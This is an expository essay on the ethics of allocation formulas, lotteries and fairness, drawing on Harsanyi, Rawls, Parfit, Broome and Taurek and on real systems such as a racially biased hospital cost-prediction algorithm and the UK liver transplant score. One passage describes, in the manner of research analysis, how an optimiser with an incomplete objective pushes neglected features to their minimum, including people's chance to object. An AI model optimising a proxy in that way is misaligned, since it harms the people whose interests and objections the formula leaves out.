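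Chen and Hooker tested such choices on realistic data by simulating a bank that divides a fixed budget among loan applicants. They took the applicants from a German data set of 1,000 people, in which 76% of the older group and 65% of those under 35 counted as good credit risks. A model predicted each applicant's chance of repaying, and an optimiser then divided the money. When the optimiser maximised the sum, older applicants received a larger share of what they had asked for than younger ones. Maximising the product narrowed this gap, even though the optimiser had no data on age group, but it also lowered the share of requests that the bank met overall. The study was small, with 200 applicants in each test, and the loan requests were randomly generated.

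### Tests that a division can pass or fail

Economists also judge a division itself, regardless of the formula that produced it. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Both patients prefer more hours to fewer, so only the 50/50 division is envy-free.

*Envy-freeness and maximum Nash welfare for mixed divisible and indivisible goods* (2023) defines a division among n people as proportional if each person's share is worth at least 1/n of what the whole would be worth to them. All 100 hours would be worth 30 units to Ana and 10 to Ben, so she needs at least 15 and he needs at least 5. Priority weighting and the product rule both give proportional divisions. Maximizing the sum gives Ben only 3.2 units and maximin gives Ana only 9.5, so neither division is proportional.

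Only maximin passes the equal-benefit test. No division of the 100 hours is both envy-free and equal in benefit, because envy-freeness requires equal hours and equal benefit requires nine times as many for Ben. A computer therefore can't follow the instruction "treat them equally" until someone specifies which kind of equality is meant.

The product rule avoids envy here partly by luck, because the result depends on Ana's and Ben's benefits levelling off in the same way. If Ben's benefit rose in direct proportion to his hours, the rule would give him 67 hours, and Ana would prefer his share. Giving everyone an equal share of every good and letting them trade is a more dependable way to reach an envy-free division. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) finds that the two methods give the same division when multiplying a person's whole bundle by any number multiplies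 its value by the same number.

The product rule can be used even when nobody can compare benefits between people. If therapy helped Ana 30 times as much as Ben, the division would still be 50/50, because multiplying one person's benefits by a constant multiplies the scores of all possible divisions by that constant, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The clinic needs an agreed zero point for each person's benefits, but no way to convert Ana's units into Ben's. The drawback is that if the clinic does know Ana would benefit 30 times as much, that knowledge doesn't affect the division.

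Indivisible goods are harder to allocate. If two patients want the same kidney, no allocation is envy-free. The product rule and maximin can't choose between the patients, at least if the clinic measures benefit as extra years of life. The patient who goes without gains zero, so the product and the minimum are zero whoever gets the kidney. A lottery would give the patients equal chances, but only one of them would get the kidney.

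### Harsanyi's argument for adding benefits up

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. It does not assume that total benefit is what matters. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, reconstruct it from three premises about gambles:

- How good a gamble is for each person follows expected utility theory.
- How good a gamble is morally also follows expected utility theory.
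- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is morally at least as good, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

It follows that one can assign numbers to how good an outcome is for each person so that the morally better gamble always has the higher expected sum. If it also makes no moral difference who occupies which position, everyone's numbers go on the same scale.

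The main step of the proof compares two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both Ana and Ben a course of therapy and tails gives neither of them anything. In the other, heads treats only Ana and tails only Ben. Each patient has a one-half chance of therapy either way, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good. Write V for moral value:

½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ana only) + ½V(Ben only)

If treating neither patient counts as zero, the value of treating both is the sum of the values of treating each alone: V(both) = V(Ana only) + V(Ben only). Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake that later writers corrected. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives another complete proof.

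One objection is to the third premise. The first coin toss always leaves the patients equal, and the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who thinks unequal outcomes are bad will prefer the first, but then has to call it morally better even though it is better for neither patient.

Sen accepted the mathematics but questioned what the numbers measure. Harsanyi's utilities are based on how good gambles are for a person, and they may not rise in proportion to the person's well-being. Suppose it is better for Ana to have a moderate level of well-being for certain than to toss a coin between twice that level and nothing. Her utility then rises more slowly than her well-being, as a square root does. If the therapy figures measure well-being and everyone's utility is its square root, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the clinic should maximise the sum of square roots, which gives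 the same 68/32 division as priority weighting.

The theorem therefore links two questions that seem separate, how much risk is worth taking within one life and how much inequality is acceptable between lives. To justify the 90/10 split with the theorem, a defender of the sum must also claim that playing double-or-quits with one's whole well-being is always as good as not gambling. Broome finds that claim implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest a defence, but it is a weak reason for leaving Ben with 10 hours. Given the premises, the right attitude to risk must be the same for everyone, and neutrality seems the natural candidate because it neither favours risk nor avoids it.

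*The Sign Estimator* (2025) also cites the theorem to justify adding up users' utilities when training a language model on their preferences, but acknowledges that its utilities concern outcomes that are certain, not gambles. Because these utilities don't cover gambles, the theorem gives no reason to add those particular numbers.

### Rawls on separate persons and Parfit on priority

Rawls thought the sum was the wrong objective because it treats a society like one large person. People sensibly accept a bad hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and *The Separateness of Persons Objection* uses this example to explain his complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If Ana and Ben were two years in one patient's life, spending 90 hours in the year when therapy works best would be reasonable, since the patient who had the lean year would also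 enjoy the good one. But Ben gets nothing from Ana's 28.5 units. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* examines the related charge that utilitarians treat people as containers for well-being and care only about how much the containers hold.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave the standard reply, which *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes. He argued that caring equally about people means giving equal weight to their interests, and adding up their benefits does this. Ben gets fewer hours because each hour does less for him, not because a unit of his benefit counts for less than a unit of Ana's. *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons* (Hirose, 2013) also denies that the separateness of persons is a reason to stop adding benefits across people.

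Rawls's objection may also apply to priority weighting. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that such weighting fails to respect the distinction between persons in much the same way as the sum does. In the example, with a at 0.5, a large enough gain to Ana still outweighs a loss to Ben, who gets nothing in return. If the objection is sound, it counts against trading one person's benefit for another's at any rate, so it can't be a reason to prefer 68/32 to 90/10.

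The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a reason of that kind in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). He starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's, in which a family has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child substantially more than moving to the city would help the disabled child. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and called this an egalitarian judgement. Parfit noticed that this judgement could rest on two beliefs. One is that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others. The other, which he named the Priority View, is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

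On the Priority View, only a person's own level matters. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe because of how high they are and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Suppose the clinic divides the hours 90/10 and an accident then wipes out most of Ana's benefit, leaving her at 3.2 like Ben. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that things are now better in one way, although nobody has gained. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. The Priority View and all the formulas in the family above avoid it, because none of them gives a higher score for making someone worse off and no one better off.

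Parfit left the amount of priority to judgement, so his argument supports a value of a above zero but no particular value. The Priority View also needs a measure of benefit that does not already include how much the benefit matters. Otherwise the clinic could describe the same decision as giving extra weight to Ben's small gain or as giving normal weight to a gain that was larger than it looked. McCarthy defends the idea that benefits to the worse off matter more, but argues that the Priority View built on it fails on conceptual and ethical grounds.

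How well off someone is also depends on more than the therapy the clinic is dividing. So far Ana and Ben have started at the same level. Suppose instead that Ana's illness leaves her at 10 on the clinic's scale before any therapy, and Ben is at 40. It would take all 100 hours to bring Ana up to 40, so maximin gives her all of them, instead of the 10 hours it gave her before. The same rule gives a different result because the clinic now measures how well each patient's life is going rather than the benefit of therapy. Before anyone can apply a formula, someone has to answer Parfit's question of whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off now, or those with the most urgent needs.

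### Large losses for tiny gains

Maximin's critics say that it accepts any loss to others for a small improvement to the worst off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets it because he is worse off, but Harsanyi thought it common sense to treat the patient who could be restored to health.

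Maximin's answer in the therapy example gets stranger as Ben becomes harder to help, because he gets more hours the less they help him. If x hours bring him only 0.1√x units of benefit, maximin gives him all but seven minutes of the 100 hours, and both patients end up with about 1 unit. Maximizing the sum would have given Ana about 30.

In Harsanyi's best-known example, someone who always avoided the worst possible outcome would turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the flight there might crash. A year earlier, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. That distinction answers the flight example but not the antibiotic example, which involves no gamble. A better answer to the antibiotic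 example is that Rawls designed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off group is large and its prospects depend on the whole system. A programmer who builds maximin into a hospital's software is using it outside the setting for which Rawls defended it.

Rawls also argued that maximizing the sum means treating the person who loses out as a mere means to other people's benefit. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource he never owned is not using him. If it were, he added, maximin would be worse in this respect, because it sacrifices one person's important need to another's trivial one. In the original therapy example, moving from the sum to maximin takes 19 units from Ana to give Ben 6.3, and it is hard to see why the separateness of persons would protect Ben but not Ana.

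Priority weighting with a moderate value of *a* avoids both extremes. A large gain to Ana can outweigh a small loss to Ben, and a gain to Ben counts for more than an equal gain to Ana, though the method offers no principle for deciding how much more.

### What an optimiser does with a formula

A manager who agreed that total benefit matters most might still give Ben 20 hours. That would lower the total by 1%, from 31.6 to 31.3, and raise Ben's benefit by 41%. Many people would consider the new total close enough to the maximum. An optimiser maximising the sum will still choose the allocation that yields 31.6, because its formula includes only the total.

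Ben gets his 10 hours only because of diminishing returns. If x hours gave Ana a benefit of 3x and Ben a benefit of x, every hour would help her three times as much, and maximising the sum would mean giving her all 100. An optimiser maximises its formula as far as the limits on the problem allow, so a preference that looks mild when a designer writes it down can produce an extreme division.

Designers can add limits of their own. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives objectives that maximise the sum while capping the harm to any individual or group, and applies them to people's preferences about kidneys and donated food, among other things. Suppose the clinic requires at least 5 units for Ben, the least that a proportional division would give him. The optimiser then gives him the 25 hours needed to meet that minimum and no more, and the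 total drops only slightly, to 31.0.

Considerations left out of the formula fare worse. If the clinic also set aside 10 hours for staff to explain the division to patients and hear their objections, turning those hours into therapy would raise the largest possible total from 31.6 to 33.2. An optimiser with the power to reassign the hours would take all ten, even if the total rose by only 0.1. The formula has no term for patients' objections, so the optimiser never weighs them.

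In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world that all draw on shared resources, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. If the machine settles on a final state, every feature left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could reduce that feature slightly, put the freed resources into one that the objective includes, and score higher.

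Losing 10 hours of explanation might be worthwhile if it allows more therapy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome may not be worse than the alternatives. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it must be worse. Roughly, if limits on resources stop extreme gains in some features from making up for extreme losses in others, and the neglected feature can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the value of the outcome for the person below any given level. In their example, a website ranks content for advertising revenue and quality of engagement but not for diversity or the well-being of its community. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, so an early trial of such a system could look like a success.

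## Fairness that the final distribution does not show

Every objective in the therapy example scores a division by the benefits that people end up with. Two decisions that produce the same division therefore get the same score, even if the winner was chosen by lottery in one case and through a cousin in the clinic's office in the other. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a two-person example to raise this objection to Harsanyi's theorem.

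### Two equal patients and a coin

Suppose the clinic has one kidney and two patients, Clara and Omar, who have the same need, the same prospects and the same time on the list. It can give the kidney to Clara outright or toss a coin. Write W(1, 0) for the score if Clara gets the kidney and W(0, 1) for the score if Omar does. An objective that treats the patients alike gives both results the same score, s. Averaging over the chances gives:

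- Kidney to Clara: W(1, 0) = s
- Fair coin: ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½s + ½s = s
- Lottery with a 90% chance for Clara: 0.9s + 0.1s = s

The sum, priority weighting, the product rule and maximin all produce this tie. A program that must return one answer can give Clara the kidney because her file comes first, and tossing a coin would not improve its score. Yet many people think only the coin toss is fair, because it gives Omar an equal chance.

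The tie follows from expected utility theory's condition on mixing gambles. If "Clara gets it" and "Omar gets it" are equally good, mixing each of them half and half with "Clara gets it" must produce two equally good gambles. The first gives it to Clara for certain, and the second is the coin toss.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep this condition for individuals but drop it for society. They instead require that when people's interests conflict over two equally good options, an even chance of each is better than either option alone. Given some standard background conditions, they prove that society's score must then be a quadratic function of people's expected benefits. A simple example is to multiply the two patients' expected benefits. Giving the kidney to Clara then scores 1 × 0 = 0, the 90/10 lottery scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the fair coin scores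 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ordinary product rule scores all three at 0 because it multiplies the benefits in each final result before averaging.

Scoring chances in this way creates a new problem. Suppose the coin favours Clara. If the clinic now applies the formula again, handing her the kidney scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.25, so it tosses again and never reaches a decision. The same problem can arise without endless tossing when there are two goods. Suppose there is one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money, worth 2 to a person who gets one and 3 to a person who gets both. The best plan is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money. But once Clara has won the health, giving Omar all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30, while keeping to the plan scores only 12 × 2 = 24.

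Epstein and Segal answer that the score after the toss should depend on what each person could have won before it. Omar had a chance to win, so he no longer has an equal claim. Their formula for updating the score keeps the original plan the best at every stage, but it works only if the system records the chances people had and lost.

Harsanyi also asked why an official's lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery that gives people their genes and circumstances. Epstein and Segal reply that their theory calls for a draw only when the options are equally good given everything that has already happened, and that the natural lottery may already have served as that draw. They don't specify how far back to count past luck. Somebody at the clinic would have to decide, for example, whether Omar's childhood illness gives him a better claim now.

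### Broome on claims and lotteries

Diamond's example shows that many people value the coin, but it doesn't explain why. Broome's explanation is that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims require equal treatment. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative, so the clinic would treat Clara and Omar with perfect fairness if it threw the kidney away. Doing so would still be terrible, because their claims also give the clinic a separate reason to satisfy them, which here outweighs fairness.

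A lottery is the second-best option. It gives the patients the same chance but still treats them unequally, because only one gets a kidney. Broome wrote that a chance provides "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which many readers took to mean that a chance is itself a small share of the good. Critics object that the loser gets nothing. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller argues that this misreads the theory, in which the lottery partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment whether or not a chance is worth anything to the loser.

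Claims can also differ in strength. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn Broome's idea into a procedure for software. If each person i has a claim of strength cᵢ, the chance of being first to receive the good is:

chance for person i = cᵢ / (sum of everyone's claims)

With claims of 0.6 and 0.4, Clara would have a 60% chance and Omar 40%. The procedure then repeats among the remaining people until the goods run out. Simply choosing the people with the strongest claims fails Broome's test because it gives the others no chance, and because it treats someone who narrowly missed out the same as someone with hardly any claim. Broome defends weighting by arguing that if people with equal claims should get equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get none.

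The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries highly implausible when one claim is much stronger than another. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, the lottery would let her die about once in a thousand draws. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, because fairness depends on the result as well as the procedure. Letting her die to save his finger would be so unfair that it is better to give her the medicine directly.

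That reply makes the theory more believable and harder to automate. According to Piller, Broome thinks no algorithm can replace judgement about whether a lottery is worth holding in a given case. Jain and colleagues propose a rule that guarantees some chance to everyone with any claim, so taken literally it would include the finger. The rule also needs a number for each claim. They concede that these numbers are uncertain but point out that a utilitarian has to estimate uncertain numbers too.

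### Taurek on whether numbers should count

Clara and Omar's case is easy in one respect, because nothing is lost by tossing the coin. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, defends tossing a coin even when more people may die as a result. In his example, six strangers will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six a one-half chance of survival, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

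Taurek argues partly from what David could reasonably accept. If the drug belonged to David, he would wrong nobody by taking it himself. If someone told him that five deaths are worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?", since his own death is the worse outcome for him. Taurek concludes that if David may prefer his own survival, another person may take David's side, so nobody has a duty to save the five.

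Taurek also denies that losses to different people add up. If fifty people each have a mild headache, nobody has a migraine. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because he would be protecting their value to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and none of the five people loses more than David does.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answers both arguments. He argues that David's permission is only to save himself. Most people think someone may keep his own arm instead of saving a stranger's life, but they don't think a bystander may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. On adding up suffering, Parfit says that fifty headaches in one life involve more suffering than one headache, and he sees no reason why the comparison should stop making sense when the headaches belong to fifty people. He also denies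 that saving the five shows less concern for David: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

Parfit still grants that the coin has something in its favour, since only the coin gives all six people an equal chance, but he thinks the extra lives outweigh this. Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that we must choose between counting people and giving them equal chances. A rescuer could consistently save five people instead of one, yet toss a coin between groups of 1,000 and 1,001.

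The difference between the options is much smaller in the philosopher Frances Kamm's sore-throat case. A rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Anyone who simply adds up benefits must choose the second option. *How to count sore throats* defends tossing a coin instead. Letting the sore throat decide would make the first person give up a 50% chance of living, which the paper argues no number of sore throats can outweigh. This is compatible with Parfit's defence of saving five lives rather than one, but it counts against always choosing the larger total benefit.

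### What a maximiser does with near-ties

Suppose a model estimates that a kidney transplant has a 0.501 chance of success for Clara and 0.499 for Omar, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. A system that maximises successful transplants gives the kidney to Clara, and does the same for every such pair, because a coin toss has a lower expected score of 0.500. Over 1,000 such pairs, the expected number of successful transplants would be 501, compared with 500 using coin tosses. But none of the 1,000 patients in Omar's position would get a kidney, whereas coin tosses would have given kidneys to about 500 of them.

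The margin of error gives the maximiser no reason to toss the coin. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that a decision-maker with a complete probability model can always achieve the highest expected utility without randomising. A lottery's expected utility is an average of its options' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

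The result changes if the decision-maker doesn't trust the probabilities. Goldberg and colleagues give each candidate a range of plausible scores and treat two candidates as unranked if their ranges overlap. Clara's range is 0.451 to 0.551 and Omar's is 0.449 to 0.549, so either could be the better candidate. If Omar is better, a clinic that always picks Clara has no chance of picking the better candidate. Tossing a fair coin gives it a one-half chance, whoever is better. A clinic that wants the best worst-case chance should therefore toss the coin, even if it cares only about results, not fairness.

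Some research funders already draw lots for this kind of reason. The Swiss National Science Foundation accepts proposals whose ranges lie wholly above a provisional funding line, rejects those wholly below it and draws lots among the rest. Other funders, including the British Academy, set a minimum standard and draw lots among the proposals that meet it. Goldberg and colleagues object that this second method can fund a proposal and reject one that is clearly better. Under the Swiss method, a proposal just below the lottery zone still gets no chance. Broome's argument about slightly weaker claims applies there too, and a weighted lottery would avoid the sudden drop in chances.

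Scores often look more precise than they are at telling people apart. Jain and colleagues cite a widely used census dataset in which 95% of people have recorded features that fit examples in both the high-income and low-income groups. A model that ranks such people has to rely on small differences that may mean nothing.

The damage grows when many organisations use the same ranking. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies by revenue have bought hiring tools from a single vendor. Suppose ten employers have the same applicants and each interviews one in ten. If all of them follow one ranking, 90% of applicants never get an interview. If each employer draws lots separately, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) never get one. The employers hold the same number of interviews in both cases, so the difference is visible only in a record of all ten employers' decisions.

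### Desert and past promises

A lottery is fair because of what happened before anyone received the good, and desert and promises also concern the past. Suppose two clinics each have one kidney and two similar patients. At the second clinic, the patient who loses had been promised the next kidney. The final distributions are the same, but only he can complain of a broken promise. Even Taurek, who would give a drug to a friend rather than save five strangers with it, says he could not do so if he had contracted to deliver it to the five.

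In Piller's example of desert, two people finish a task early, and one of them can go home. They would enjoy the time off equally, so total benefit gives no reason to choose one over the other. If one did far more of the work, sending the other home seems unfair, but if their contributions were nearly the same, a weighted lottery seems reasonable.

Past suffering can matter even when nobody has earned or promised anything. In an example from Parfit, many people spent yesterday in agony while one person had only minor pain. Today someone can spare that person a day of agony or spare each of the many a day of minor pain. Applied only to today, a maximin rule favors helping the one person. Applied to both days, it doesn't favor him, because whoever isn't helped will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain.

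Designers can include history in a system's data, as the US transplant network does when it gives past organ donors priority, but the reason for including it still matters. A system that maximises years of life would favour past donors only if this encouraged more people to donate, and would stop if a study found no such effect. Someone who thinks donors deserve priority would keep the rule anyway.

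### Reasons that people can accept or contest

The loser of a fair draw may still want to know why he should accept the result. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2021) argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough. It must also be true that the loser could easily have won. This requirement may be harder for a computer to meet than it seems. If a clinic breaks ties using a digit from patient numbers it assigned years ago, the winner was already fixed when the two patients fell ill, even if nobody knew who it would be.

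In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that people who lose because of a score are entitled to answers. He starts from Rawls's idea of the basic structure, the main institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Gabriel considers AI systems part of this structure because they now influence who gets welfare payments, public housing, loans and parole. These systems deeply affect people's prospects, and without regulation their many separate decisions could add up to inequalities that undermine citizens' equal standing.

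Rawls held that the grounds of such institutions should stand up to public scrutiny. Gabriel infers from this that an organisation can't justify using AI in these areas by its own private goals, such as lower costs, but has to offer a rationale that citizens with different moral beliefs could accept. Gabriel also infers that developers have a duty to test their systems before use and to explain in non-technical language how they perform, so that the public can debate them.

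Credit scoring shows why a record of accurate predictions isn't enough to justify a decision. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's point that labelling a borrower a risk and charging him more for a loan makes him more likely to default. The lender's prediction may then come true partly because the lender made it. A borrower who sees the reasons for the label can challenge it before that happens.

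Gabriel argues that citizens are entitled to a justification even if the system has made no mistake. This goes further than defending explanations only as a way to catch errors, in which case a maximiser would provide them as long as they improved its score. He extends the argument, more tentatively, to powerful technologies outside the basic structure. He answers the objection that this would crowd out private experiments by arguing that people are freer when the public can regulate practices that might interfere with their lives. His argument is strongest for public benefits, where the state can compel people to live with the result.

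### Writing the process into the outcome

A defender of maximising can accept nearly everything said so far but argue that the outcome was described incompletely, because "Clara has the kidney" leaves out how she got it. The defender can then score "Clara has the kidney after a fair toss" higher than "Clara has the kidney because her file came first". Philosophers call this consequentialising, because it turns a consideration that seems to compete with good consequences into one of the consequences.

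Let f be the extra value of a fair toss, and let a transplant count as 1. Giving Clara the kidney outright scores 1. Tossing the coin scores ½(1 + f) + ½(1 + f) = 1 + f, so the maximiser now prefers the coin without violating any condition of expected utility theory. It also has no reason to toss again after Clara wins, because the history already contains a fair toss and a second one adds no value.

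The same term shows how much fairness would have to be worth in the other cases:

| Choice | Choosing the larger total | Average with a coin | A coin is better if f is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 or 0.499 of a successful transplant | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.001 transplants |
| 1,001 lives or 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000.5 | 0.5 lives |
| 5 lives or 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 lives |
| 50 lives or 1 | 50 | 25.5 | 24.5 lives |

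A value of f between 0.5 and 2 lives fits the common view that a coin toss should settle close cases but not the choice between five people and one. No fixed, finite f fits Taurek's view, since he would toss the coin however large the group was.

Consequentialising appeals to some people who take fairness seriously. In *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, Peterson argues on purely consequentialist grounds that governments should distribute pandemic flu vaccine by lottery. Piller says that Broome consequentialises fairness too, because Broome weighs it against other goods when deciding what people ought to do. But Broome does not derive his principle that equal claims call for equal treatment from any such weighing.

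Critics think this last point exposes a weakness. The toss has value in the formula because people had already judged it fair, so the formula records their judgement without explaining it. It also rules out little. If designers may add anything to the description of an outcome, a clinic that favours its director's friends can add a term for friendship and maximise that. The theory gives no grounds for criticising the clinic until somebody answers the moral question it started with, which is what features of a process deserve a score.

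If the formula adds f for every fair toss, an optimiser can also raise its score by arranging more tosses, perhaps by holding back a kidney until a second patient needs it. A designer can block this by penalising unfairness instead of rewarding fairness. But if the penalty is high enough, the best-scoring option is to throw the kidney away, because then nobody gets less than anybody else. Parfit suggests an alternative for people who don't want to represent every moral reason as a better or worse outcome. They can say that one person's claim is more urgent even though meeting it doesn't prevent the worse outcome.

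It is harder to put a value on reasons than on a toss. A designer could add a term for each explanation the clinic sends, but Omar can demand a justification for the whole scoring method, including the number chosen for f.

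## Automated allocations that drew moral objections

Patients, parents and benefit claimants have demanded that agencies justify automated allocations, sometimes in court. This section describes what they objected to in five systems. A US program for choosing patients and a British score for allocating donor livers ranked people by a prediction, and an optimiser produced a Boston school timetable. The systems for home care in Arkansas and income support in South Africa applied fixed rules without optimising anything. Except in the South African case, most of the evidence dates from before 2025 and describes the systems as they worked then.

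### Care management in US hospitals

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Because hospitals can't observe this in advance, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software to predict who those patients will be.

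*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for a care program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

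Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

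The program predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. All these patients had insurance, but insured people may still have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and some distrust doctors. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

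In October 2019, two New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group to stop using the program it sold unless it could show that the program did not discriminate. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true, but it justifies using the program only if hospitals needed to predict cost.

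Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was reasonable to predict. Hospitals run care management programmes partly to save money, and actuaries also compared the ten most widely used prediction programs by how well they predicted cost. But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

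To measure how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions of the program in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each version placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the program predicted | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
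|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each version was the most accurate at finding what its designers had told it to find, but the other two were nearly as accurate. The choice between them still almost doubled the Black share of the top group, an effect that someone comparing only their accuracy might have missed.

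The hospital's doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Filling the same number of places at random from patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

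The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, using the same data and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

Hospitals still use predicted cost. In December 2024 the health system of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), changed how it enrols some older patients in a care programme. The programme's nurses contact about 250 of the system's 480,000 primary care patients each month. UCLA's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients in Complex Care* is the registration for a study of the change. Whether a cost model repeats the bias of 2019 depends on which costs it predicts and on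 who has trouble getting care, so its developers would have to check.

### The UK's score for donor livers

In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, began offering many donor livers to adults according to a Transplant Benefit Score. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. From the records of earlier patients, statisticians built one model that predicts how long a patient would live without a transplant and another that predicts how long the patient would live with the liver on offer. Both count only the next five years:

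Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without it

The service offers the liver first to the patient with the highest score, which maximises the expected gain from each liver within the five-year window.

The five-year window affects young patients most. Suppose that Grace, who is 62, can expect to live 1.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, while Liam, who is 28, can expect 2.6 without and 4.6 with. The score is the difference, which is 2.8 for Grace and 2.0 for Liam, so Grace gets the liver. Now suppose the statisticians could count whole lifetimes, and that with a transplant Grace would live 14 years and Liam 35. If neither would outlive the five years without one, Grace would gain 12.5 years and Liam 32.4. The score leaves out almost all of Liam's gain because it comes after the fifth year.

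Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Attia and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, confirmed that livers had gone from younger to older patients after the change. They also reported the main point in the score's defence, which is that fewer patients were dying in the short term while they waited and death rates on the list had become more equal across age groups. The older patients who gained had previously been at greater risk of dying on the list, so they could call the old arrangement unfair.

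A short window also has a practical advantage. To predict survival 30 years after a transplant, statisticians would have to rely on patients who had surgery 30 years ago, when techniques and drugs were worse. A five-year forecast is more reliable, but it leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain.

In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues had identified a more straightforward fault, which was apparent without weighing the young against the old. The score could make the implausible prediction that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than a similar patient who did not have cancer.

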